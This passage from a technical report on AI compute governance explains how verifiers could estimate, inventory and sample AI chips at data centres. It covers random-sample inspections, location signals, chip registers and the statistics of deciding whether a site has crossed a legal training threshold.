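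The paper calls these "chips", but the numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figure for China as 1.16 million H100-equivalents, close to the paper's 1.12 million. The million or so that would remain untraced by the paper's estimate would therefore fill one campus the size of Abilene, not two and a half.

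The untraced remainder is also very uncertain. Epoch AI (2026) discovered in April that it had been counting some of Oracle's chips under both Oracle and "Other", which had inflated "Other" by about a million H100-equivalents. That error was as large as the quantity that the paper treats as possibly hidden. Epoch AI (2026) had also used Amazon's data centres to estimate the number of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, but cut the estimate to 1.4 million when Amazon published sales volumes.

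The ownership data still stops at the end of 2025, so more recent figures change little. By then, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI has since added an estimate for chips smuggled into China. Koopmanschap and Barten could match only 15% of the total to known sites. Epoch AI now puts the share at 45%, so a large part of the world's chips still can't be matched to a building even though their owners are known.

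Ownership data doesn't show where chips are, because chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers can then go to any country where the owner has a data centre, and may take months to start work. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI essay from May 2026, estimated that only 16 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. A verifier who compared sales with working chips would find a gap of about 4 million H100-equivalents, even if nobody had hidden any chips.

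Nor does ownership identify the user, as Epoch AI's separate estimates of who uses the chips make clear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main source of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
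| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own sites |

OpenAI probably used more computing than any other developer but owned almost none of the hardware. DeepMind used only about a third of what Google owned, because Google rents some of its chips to outside customers and uses some for its other products. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the estimated 16 million in operation. Assigning all of an owner's chips to its own AI laboratory would roughly triple the figure for DeepMind and assign almost none to OpenAI and Anthropic.

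### One developer with many landlords

The training laws count a developer's operations wherever they happen, but a developer may rent from several landlords and share a building with other developers. The verifier therefore has to calculate the operations for each batch of chips, then add up the totals for the batches assigned to each developer.

Suppose three developers rent H100s at two sites for 30 days, at 40% utilisation, and each trains one model on all the chips it rents. In units of 10²⁶ operations:

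| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.62 (30,000 chips) | 0.51 (25,000 chips) | 1.13 |
| Developer B | 0.62 (30,000 chips) | None | 0.62 |
| Developer C | None | 0.21 (10,000 chips) | 0.21 |
| Site total | 1.23 | 0.72 | 1.95 |

Under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, only developer A has to report. An inspector who looked at each site's total would suspect Site 1 and clear Site 2, but no developer has crossed the threshold at either site alone. The owner of Site 1 couldn't identify the reportable model from its own records, because it doesn't know what A did at Site 2.

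Some companies both supply and rent computing. Google rents computing to Anthropic and Meta, and also rents it from SpaceX. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and also competes with it. Anthropic's suppliers at the end of 2025 were mainly Amazon and Google, so a verifier who kept using that list after May 2026 would have missed all the computing Anthropic rented from SpaceX at Colossus 1.

A developer can list all the companies it rents from, but it also has a reason to leave one out. Asking every cloud company to name its customers would provide an independent list, as long as each company knows who its customers are. Koopmanschap and Barten found checks on customers' identities in only two of the eight treaty proposals. Without these checks, an outside researcher often can't assign even a well-documented building to its users. Epoch AI says that who uses a site, and how much of it they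 use, is often secret.

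## Checking a declaration on site

Contracts and invoices can show who owns a batch of chips, but an inspector still has to visit the site to confirm that the chips are there. Checking all 50,000 chips in a building would take too long, so the inspector compares a random sample with the operator's list. Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades, and much of it also suits chips.

### The inspection in order

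1. Get the list. The operator supplies one row per chip, with its serial number, type, building, rack position and state. It also supplies a floor plan of every rack position and room, including empty racks, storerooms and unfinished halls.
2. Fix a date and time. The list has to describe the site at that moment.
3. Compare the list with deliveries. Invoices, repair logs and return slips should account for every chip that has entered or left.
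4. Draw the sample. The inspector picks random chips from the list and random positions from the floor plan.
5. Inspect the chips and positions in the sample.
6. Reconcile any differences with the operator's records.
7. Keep the result current with seals, cameras or repeat visits.

The operator must hand over the list before the inspector draws the sample. Otherwise the operator could correct only the entries the inspector was going to check. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the same rule to records of computing. The operator commits to its records first, and the inspector then chooses some at random.

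To illustrate the third step, suppose an operator has received 50,400 B200s for a building, returned 50 faulty ones and kept 350 as spares. The list should show 50,000 chips in racks and 350 in a storeroom. If the storeroom contains only 100, 250 chips are missing, even though every rack matches the list.

The fifth step is difficult. A GB200 NVL72 rack holds its 72 chips in 18 trays, and an inspector can't read the marking on a chip without pulling out its tray and stopping the tray's work. Reading serial numbers through software is much quicker, but the operator controls the software. A chip with a secret cryptographic key can give better evidence by signing a random number that the inspector has just chosen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but doubt that it would withstand an attack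 by a capable government. An inspector could check the whole sample electronically and also pull out a few trays.

Some differences will be innocent, because operators routinely replace faulty hardware. If an operator replaced 1% of its chips each month, a week-old list of 50,000 would have about 117 outdated entries, and a sample of 2,900 would probably include about seven of them. The repair log should have a record of each of those replacements.

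Even one difference that the records can't explain is serious. If one entry in a sample of 60 is false, the list could contain only that false entry or, at 95% confidence, as many as about 3,800. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases. The operator would disclose more at each stage until both sides can attribute the difference to an error or to cheating. Without such a procedure, a cheating operator could dismiss every finding as a malfunction, and an honest one could be accused of cheating over a clerical mistake.

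### How many chips to check

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material around the world. Its safeguards manual, IAEA (1982), gives a formula for the sample size:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of false items the inspector wants to be able to detect, and b is the accepted chance of missing them all. The inspector rounds n up to a whole number.

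A random sample of n items misses any particular false item with a probability of 1 − n/N, so it misses all d false items with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

The manual calculates d by dividing the amount of material that would matter by the average amount in each item. In one example, a plant has 12,000 items containing 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspector wants a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. Dividing 1,500 by 20 gives a d of 75, so the inspector needs to check a sample of 470 items.

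For chips, d can be based on a legal limit, because chips missing from a declared building may be running in an undeclared one. The table assumes a list of 50,000 B200s and b = 5%.

| Missing chips to detect | Why that number | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 19,800 | The 2023 US order's cluster limit, at 8 bits | 8 |
| 6,400 | Could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation | 24 |
| 2,500 | 5% of the list | 60 |
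| 500 | 1% of the list | 299 |
| 334 | Just over the BIS limit for restricted firms | 447 |
| 50 | 0.1% of the list | 2,908 |
| 7 | More than 16 H100-equivalents | About 17,400 |

For the highest limits, an inspector could check the sample in a morning. Under the strictest treaty proposal, the inspector would have to check more than a third of the building. The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary when d is a large share of N, as in the first two rows.

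To get the 95% chance of detecting 50 false entries, the inspector has to draw the chips individually, which means visiting almost every rack. Checking 41 whole racks would save time and cover enough chips (2,952), but if all 50 false entries were in the same rack, the inspector would have only a 6% chance of choosing that rack from the 695 in the building.

The formula also assumes that the inspector always recognises a false item. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this assumption matters. It plans inspections of used reactor fuel with three instruments. The quickest takes an experienced inspector three seconds per fuel assembly but detects a theft only if all the fuel pins are gone. The slowest takes seven minutes per assembly and can detect a single missing pin.

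For a pond of 2,500 assemblies, a plan with 100 checks, 25 of them using the slowest instrument, had as little as a 13% chance of detecting a theft. Raising that chance to 90% took 1,094 checks and about 53 hours of measurement, which the researchers considered unrealistic. At a data centre, glancing at a rack is quick but won't reveal an empty tray, while opening every tray would be far too slow. If checks detected only half the false chips, the sample would have to grow from 60 to about 120.

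Repeat visits can make up for small samples. Checking 60 entries out of 50,000 has only a 6% chance of finding any of 50 false entries. With a new random sample every month, the chance rises to 51% over a year if the number of false entries stays the same. Even a low chance may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya argues that an operator trying to stay hidden won't cheat if the loss from getting caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. At 6%, the loss would have to be about 17 times the gain.

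### Chips that aren't on the list

A sample from the list can show that declared chips are missing, but it can't reveal chips that the operator left off it. An operator trying to stay below a threshold has a reason to leave chips off. In nuclear safeguards, too, a sample supports conclusions only about a facility's "declared items" (*Statistics applied to safeguards*).

Suppose the 2023 order still applied and an operator declared 19,000 B200s, just below the limit of about 19,800 at 8 bits, in a building that contains 25,000. All 19,000 declared chips are in the right racks, so the inspector could check every one and find nothing wrong. The other 6,000 can't be in the sample because they weren't declared.

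The inspector can find the undeclared chips by sampling rack positions on the floor, noting what is at each one and then looking it up in the list. The 6,000 chips would fill 84 racks. If the building has 695 rack positions, then by the same formula a sample of 25 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared rack.

Looking at a rack takes much less time than checking its chips. An inspector who spent a minute on each could look at all 695 rack positions in under twelve hours, so sampling the positions may be unnecessary. Counting every rack and sampling the chips inside is probably the best use of a short visit.

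The floor plan can also be false. An operator could leave out a room or label a hall of AI servers as storage. The inspector can visit every room, since there are far fewer rooms than racks, and can compare the building's outside measurements with the plan. The inspector can also check what each electrical panel supplies. The building's meters would register the power drawn by the 6,000 undeclared chips unless the operator had switched them off for the visit.

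None of this finds chips at a site that the operator never declared.

### Sites that open in phases

Krieger and colleagues assumed that the pond's inventory wouldn't grow, as when a reactor has shut down for good. But the inventory at a campus like Abilene grows every few weeks, so each batch of chips needs its own list, reference date and sample.

Inspectors can sample each building separately without weakening the inspection. The IAEA manual shows that if the sample for each part of a plant is calculated using the full amount the inspection is meant to detect, the chance of detection stays as intended however a thief divides the theft between the parts. Six Abilene buildings with 50,000 chips each would need 60 checks apiece, or 360 in total, to detect 2,500 false entries anywhere on the campus. Treating the campus as a single list of 300,000 chips would also require 360 checks.

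But this works only if the chips stay where they are. An operator 5,000 chips short of its declaration could show the inspector a full Building 3, move the racks to Building 5 and show them again the next month. With 60 checks in each building, the inspector would have a less than 1% chance of drawing the same chip twice.

Comparing the complete lists easily reveals this if the operator reports the same serial numbers twice. If it invents new serial numbers for Building 5, a tenth of the entries there will be false, and 60 checks will find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. However, these checks require a way to identify chips that the operator can't fake, because an inspector who reads only stickers could miss the trick.

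An operator with too many chips could also move the surplus into an unfinished building, where the inspector doesn't expect working hardware. The search should therefore include unfinished halls, loading bays and storerooms. If a rule covers clusters in development, as the 2023 order did, chips in an unfinished hall might count even before anyone switches them on.

The safest approach is to inspect all the buildings at once. If there aren't enough inspectors for that, the operator can stop moving racks between buildings until the visit is over, and cameras at the doors can check that it does. Contractors will still need to get in and out of the unfinished buildings, so the inspectors also have to log each rack that passes the gate.

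Seals and cameras serve the same purpose after the visit. According to NEI Magazine, nuclear inspectors use them partly so they can re-verify the material less often. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras on the chips and controls around the perimeter if routine visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being removed. A data centre is harder to seal than a store of nuclear material because technicians have to open racks for repairs. A seal on a loading door or an unused hall is more practical than one on every rack, and the inspector can check each broken seal against the repair log.

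### What chips can report about themselves

Chips could report their own location, which would save some visits. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which sends back proof of its identity. The round-trip time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 km from the server. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied its secret key to another device.

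The method has worked in a demonstration with H100s. It could help show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but it probably couldn't show which building the chip is in. Abilene and Shackelford County are about 20 km apart, which changes the round-trip time by only 0.2 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could hide that difference. Chips that are switched off or disconnected don't respond, so the number of responses gives only a minimum count.

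Nvidia already offers operators a service that counts their chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the service, Fleet Intelligence, had become generally available at no charge. The operator installs a small program on each server, which reports the server's chips, power use, temperature and faults, and sees its whole fleet on one screen, grouped by site. Nvidia says the service also runs a daily integrity check, in which each chip signs a description of its state and Nvidia confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

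The signed check is more useful to a verifier than the total on the screen. An inspector could choose 60 chips from the list, ask the operator to run the check on them and compare the results with the declaration. Each result would be good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip was running. But the check doesn't work on Hopper chips such as the H100, and the service doesn't cover chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

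Nvidia built the service for maintenance, and an operator could easily use it to understate a fleet. According to *Inventory*, part of Nvidia's instructions for the service, the operator has to enrol each server, and the program passes on the site labels the operator gave it. A server the operator never enrolled doesn't appear, and one in Ohio can be labelled as being in Texas. In announcing the service, Nvidia stressed that use was optional and that its chips had no hardware tracking technology.

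### Proposals for closer monitoring

Several proposals go beyond counting chips and try to verify what the chips are doing, and the two tasks depend on each other. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that accounts for its chip-hours to show that too few are left over for a forbidden training run. A building with 50,000 B200s has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 34 million, the other 2 million could provide about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation. If the inspector had also missed 6,000 undeclared chips, these could add another 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations without appearing in the accounts.

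Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, each of which would ideally be enough to verify an agreement on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think the technical methods could be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. Staff could be especially useful for finding undeclared chips, because installing and running a hall of servers takes many people. How well this works depends on how many employees know about the chips and how loyal they are to the operator.

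In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables record the data that passes through. The verifier receives only hashes, short codes that can be used to check whether a record has been changed but don't reveal its content. Later, the verifier picks some records at random, and the operator puts the originals into a secure computer at the site. The computer outputs only the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work was training.

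The design should fit existing hardware and take weeks or months to install. Ideally, it would cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors. Cankaya presents it as a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. The design still needs guards, cameras and random inspections, because a chip connected through an unmonitored cable would leave no record.

| Method | What it requires | Readiness | What it shows about the chip count | What it exposes |
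|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit with a random sample | Access to the halls and a full list | Usable now | The count on that day | Chip types, layout, timing of purchases |
| Cameras and seals | The verifier's equipment on site | Usable now | Whether chips have moved since the visit | Movements of staff and hardware |
| Location signals | A secure key in each chip and trusted servers | Demonstrated, but not proven secure against governments | A minimum number in a wide area | Rough location |
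| Network monitoring | Devices on the cables and a secure computer on site | Draft design | Little, except which monitored chips did the work | Only the agreed answers, if the design is secure |
| Power and other sensors | Sensors, and separate trusted chips to re-run some of the work | Unsolved technical problems | A minimum at full load | Patterns of use |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Access to staff and protection for them | Mostly ready | Possible undeclared chips or rooms | Whatever the staff reveal |

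The methods that are ready now tend to be more intrusive than those still in development. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that inspectors with enough access can often do without the technology. A government or company might not grant that access, because a rival could use a complete list of serial numbers to work out how fast an operator was growing and which chips it preferred.

An operator could protect its list the way Cankaya protects records of computing, by handing over a hash of each entry and revealing only the entries in the sample. The inspector could still be sure that the operator hadn't changed the list afterwards. But hashes alone wouldn't let the inspector catch chips that appear twice by searching the whole list for repeated serial numbers or comparing it with invoices. A computer at the site might solve this by running those comparisons and reporting only the result,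 if both sides trusted it.

Opinions differ on how far tamper-proof hardware could replace guards. Scher and Thiergart discuss sealing each chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. In 2024 they estimated that these enclosures would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Cankaya expects no such protection to be fully reliable against a capable government in the near future, and so assumes that people or cameras will watch the hardware.

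### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for data centres, partly because a government could spread a training run over many small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and is too small for satellites to find reliably. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips.

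Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that work other than AI used more than 80% of data centres' power, though AI's share has probably grown since then. A rule that made countries declare every data centre above 5 MW would cover many irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could record each chip as it left the factory, and owners would update the record whenever they sold or moved one.

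With such a register, a verifier could compare sales with declarations for each site, not just for a whole country, and know before entering a building how many undeclared chips to look for. The verifier could also use the register to find undeclared sites.

The main weakness of such a register is that chip makers have already sold millions of chips without one, and owners would have to declare those themselves. New chips will gradually outnumber these older chips, but for several years a government could build a hidden cluster from old stock. A register would also need the cooperation of every country with a suitable factory, including China, where Huawei gets some of its chips made.

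Owners report each move themselves, so someone still has to inspect data centres to check that the chips are where the register lists them. Scher and Thiergart recommend both the register and inspections. They think focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are less able than governments to hide a site. For a treaty between rivals, they expect the chip register to be more reliable.

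### Legal powers to count chips

No law described so far gives a regulator a routine count of the chips at a site. An inspector could compare an operator's list with Europe's energy reports or the monthly export reports under the BIS rule, but neither shows what is in the racks.

The US Congress was close to requiring location checks in late 2026. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says the Chip Security Act would require a way to locate chips. Site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips would all be acceptable. Sworn statements are the weakest of these because they are another declaration by the company.

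The chip industry's trade association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which both chambers still had to pass.

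Even if it becomes law, the bill may do little to help count the chips at Abilene. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said the aim is to be able to tell which country an exported chip goes to. The bill presumably wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, and knowing which country chips are in doesn't reveal how many are in a building.

International inspections look more distant. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries agreed in September to start talks by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to share methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The article does not report him mentioning chip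 counts or data centre inspections.

President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said they agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the meeting included this. Trump has also said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The incident channel could carry a warning about a dangerous system, but it wouldn't give either country a list of the other's chips or a right to check one.

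## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Few verifiers have a right to inspect these sites, so they will often have to decide from outside evidence whether a site is over a legal limit. That evidence gives a range of possible values, which they must compare with a single number. In a hypothetical example, a site's owner starts installing B200s on day 0 and adds 10,000 a month, or about 333 a day. The limit is 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, like the cluster threshold in the revoked American order.

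NVIDIA lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for a GB200 NVL72 rack and 360 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. Dividing by 72 chips, and then by two to remove sparsity, gives 5 × 10¹⁵ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. SemiAnalysis lists the same two figures without sparsity. The limit is therefore 20,000 chips, which the site reaches on day 60. (The earlier figure of 19,800 came from Epoch AI's slightly higher speed for the same chip.)

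### Six weeks of doubt

Suppose outsiders can estimate the number of chips to within a factor of 1.4, which is the accuracy Epoch AI claims for 80% of its IT power estimates. Two estimates mark the edges of the doubtful zone:

20,000 ÷ 1.4 = about 14,300

20,000 × 1.4 = 28,000

If the estimate is between 14,300 and 28,000 chips, the verifier can't tell whether the site has crossed the 20,000-chip threshold, because the true count could be on either side of it. Even if the estimate happened to be exactly right every day, the verifier couldn't decide for about six weeks, from day 43 to day 84.

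A consistent error makes this worse. If the estimates were always too low by a factor of 1.4, they wouldn't reach 28,000 until the site had 39,200 chips, on day 118. The verifier would confirm the crossing 58 days late.

Six weeks is also optimistic because it assumes outsiders can follow the chips as they arrive. If the cooling went in first, as it did at Abilene, an estimate for a 50,000-chip building could be well above the limit on day 0, before any chips had arrived.

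### Adding records and an inventory

Delivery invoices and electricity meter readings can narrow the range without a visit. The invoices give the maximum number of chips the site can have, and the meter readings give the minimum. The table is based on the assumptions that deliveries run 2,000 chips ahead of installation and that the chips' peak draw is 82% of their rated power, as in the H100 training test described earlier.

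| Day | Chips installed | Outside range | Most, from deliveries | Fewest, from meters | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 7,100–14,000 | 12,000 | 8,200 | No |
| 45 | 15,000 | 10,700–21,000 | 17,000 | 12,300 | No, because of the deliveries |
| 60 | 20,000 | 14,300–28,000 | 22,000 | 16,400 | Open |
| 75 | 25,000 | 17,900–35,000 | 27,000 | 20,500 | Yes, because of the meters |
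| 90 | 30,000 | 21,400–42,000 | 32,000 | 24,600 | Yes |

Using both the invoices and the meter readings shortens the period of doubt from 41 days to 19, from day 54 to day 73. But each record depends on an assumption that the operator could break. If one delivery is missing from the invoices, the upper limit on the number of chips is too low. If 2 MW of storage equipment shares the AI servers' meter, the lower limit is too high by about 950 chips.

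An inventory leaves much less uncertainty. Suppose an inspector counts every rack, so that no chips are missing from the operator's list, and then checks 60 listed chips at random. If all 60 are genuine, the inspector can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the listed chips are genuine. Doubt about whether the site has crossed the threshold then remains only while the list has between 20,000 and about 21,050 entries, a range this site passes through in three days. Checking 299 chips and finding them all genuine would shorten that period to less than a day.

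The inspector doesn't have to visit on the day the threshold is crossed. An inventory on day 50 would find about 16,700 chips, and the operator's installation log could then date the crossing to within a few days, if the inspector trusts the log for that short period.

### How soon the site could train a reportable model

Suppose the owner stops at 50,000 chips and a developer trains with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation:

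50,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁹) = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

An error of a factor of 1.4 in the number of chips changes the 23 days to anything from 17 to 32.

Utilisation is at least as uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the main part of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. B200s may achieve higher utilisation. The same run would take 62 days at 15% and 26 days at 35%.

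To combine the two uncertainties, the verifier can treat each as a factor. The range from 15% to 35% is a factor of about 1.53 either side of 23%. If the errors in chips and utilisation are unrelated, both are unlikely to be at their worst together, and the combined factor comes from the squares of the logarithms:

ln(combined factor) = √((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.53)²) = 0.54

That gives a factor of about 1.7. Starting from 23% utilisation, the run takes 40 days, with a range of about 24 to 69. Multiplying the two factors would give 2.1 and a range of 19 to 86 days, but that range is right only if both errors are at their limits in the same direction.

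The developer also doesn't have to wait for all 50,000 chips. If every chip joined the run on the day it was installed, at 40% utilisation, the total after t days would be 1.44 × 10²² × t². This reaches 10²⁶ on day 83, when the site has about 27,800 chips. Real training runs don't grow this smoothly, but in this example the run reaches 10²⁶ one day before a verifier with only outside estimates could be sure that the site had passed the cluster limit.

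### What the site could train and what it did train

All of these dates are the earliest possible, because they assume that the site only trains one model. Developers use most of their computing for other things. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. They estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

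In a full year, the 50,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, sixteen times the threshold. If half went to research and 9.6% of that half to final training runs, those runs would total about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold even if they all went into one model. This illustration is rough because the two shares come from different years and the 9.6% is a share of spending, not operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably higher. A law that counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, as the EU's does, would also include some of what Denain and Wu leave out.

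It is therefore much easier to use a site's capacity to show that it couldn't have crossed the threshold than to show that it did. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verifiers locate the chips, exclude the facilities that couldn't support a large training run, and then check what the others are doing. The exclusions are safe only if the excluded sites can't work together on a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to limit training at a site without removing any chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but very slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' requests, because text needs little bandwidth, but it couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training requires. A chip count alone would greatly overstate the size of the training run such a site could manage.

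### Sources that share an error

A second estimate should reduce doubt only if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a company says its building has 42 MW of IT power. An analyst converts this to 20,000 chips, and a newspaper multiplies the chip count by the price of a chip to get the building's value. If the 42 MW was really facility power, the analyst and the newspaper are both wrong, and their agreement is no evidence for the company's figure.

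For two estimates that are each good to a factor of 1.4, the gain from averaging depends on how closely their errors are related:

| Relation between the errors | Factor for the average | Days of doubt at the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.27 | 29 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.34 | 35 |
| Identical | 1.40 | 41 |

Errors in different estimates are usually partly related. One analyst might estimate power from chillers and another from generator permits, so their power figures are independent. But if both assume a type of chip that draws 1.2 kW and the chips really draw 1.4 kW, both will overestimate the number of chips by 17%. Averaging their chip counts reduces the error from the power estimates but not the error from assuming the wrong chip type. A verifier can instead average the power estimates, convert the result to chips once, and make a separate allowance for the wrong chip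 type.

Denain and Wu handled a similar problem in their simulation. They thought utilisation and the price of computing depended mostly on market conditions, so in each of 50,000 trials they drew one value for utilisation and one for price, and applied both to every model. Separate draws for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the final range too narrow.

The simplest way to avoid counting the same evidence twice is to trace each figure back to whoever first measured or stated it. If two figures lead to the same company statement, the verifier should keep the one closer to the original and drop the other. The verifier shouldn't average two independent estimates that differ by far more than their stated errors, such as 12,000 and 40,000 chips, because at least one probably contains a mistake.

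The result also needs a date, because a week-old estimate of the invented site is already 2,300 chips too low. A usable entry might read: "Day 60: about 20,000 B200s installed in Buildings 1 and 2, 80% range 14,300 to 28,000, from an image taken on day 58. Limit: 20,000. Undecided." Epoch AI presents its estimates of each developer's computing power in a similar form. Because the intervals for the top two developers overlap so much, it concludes only that OpenAI "may have had a narrow lead".

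### The cost of being wrong

When a measurement is close to the limit, a verifier will sometimes accuse an operator wrongly and sometimes miss a real crossing. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), covers the same problem, with examples that include motor oil and speeding. If the range of possible values extends past the limit, the guide treats the case as undecided unless the inspector also knows how likely the different values are. When the best estimate is close to the limit, a decision based on that estimate alone can be wrong up to half the time.

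An inspector can make one kind of mistake rarer by moving the point of decision, but the other kind then becomes more common. Where to put that point depends on the cost of each mistake. Acting makes sense when:

chance that the site is over the limit > cost of a false finding ÷ (cost of a false finding + cost of a missed one)

The verifier should act at a 10% chance that the threshold has been crossed if missing a crossing would do nine times as much harm as a false finding, but wait for a 90% chance if a false finding would do nine times as much harm as a miss.

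Some responses are far more burdensome than others. Baker and colleagues list options for an ambiguous case, from a request for clarification up to partial penalties. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and the estimates assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's 80% figure isn't enough to confirm that assumption.

| Response | Chance required | Outside estimate needed | Day reached |
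|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator for clarification | 10% | 14,300 | 43 |
| Start a focused investigation | 25% | 16,800 | 50 |
| Demand more intrusive checks | 50% | 20,000 | 60 |
| Demand a temporary pause | 90% | 28,000 | 84 |
| Impose a penalty | 99.9% | 45,000 | 135 |

The last row uses the standard from the OIML guide's example of a speeding ticket. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h should wait for a reading of about 107 km/h. Being equally sure that the invented site has crossed its limit requires an estimate of 45,000 chips, more than double the limit. By day 135, the site could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁶ training operations. Outside estimates are therefore much too imprecise to justify a penalty, though they are good enough to justify an inquiry.

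A wrongly imposed pause that idled 20,000 chips would waste about $168 million a month, at the $8,400 a month per chip that Google pays SpaceX. The operator might also have to reveal commercial secrets to show that it had not crossed the threshold. The harm from missing a crossing depends on the rule. If the law only requires a report, the regulator receives it a few weeks late, but if a treaty bans the training run, the parties may find out only after the model has been trained.

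Even when a threshold has clearly been crossed, it may be unclear who is responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them sooner than an international verifier would. A report from a cloud company would suggest that its customer is responsible, but if the company doesn't report the violation, it may be complicit.

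### Choices for whoever writes the rule

Much of the doubt is avoidable, because it comes from the wording of the rule and not from the evidence. The invented site crosses the same limit of 10²⁰ operations per second on very different days:

| Wording | Chips needed at the site | Day of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, 8-bit speed, no sparsity | 20,000 | 60 |
| The same, with sparsity | 10,000 | 30 |
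| 16-bit speed, no sparsity | 40,000 | 120 |
| Operational chips, if each takes a month to start work | 20,000 operational | 90 |
| Company total, if the owner has 12,000 B200s elsewhere | 8,000 | 24 |
| A duty to report that begins at the limit divided by 1.4 | 14,300 | 43 |

The term "operation" needs a definition too. The proposed reporting rule in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations, as the TPP formula does. Counting it as one would also move the date of crossing the threshold to day 120.

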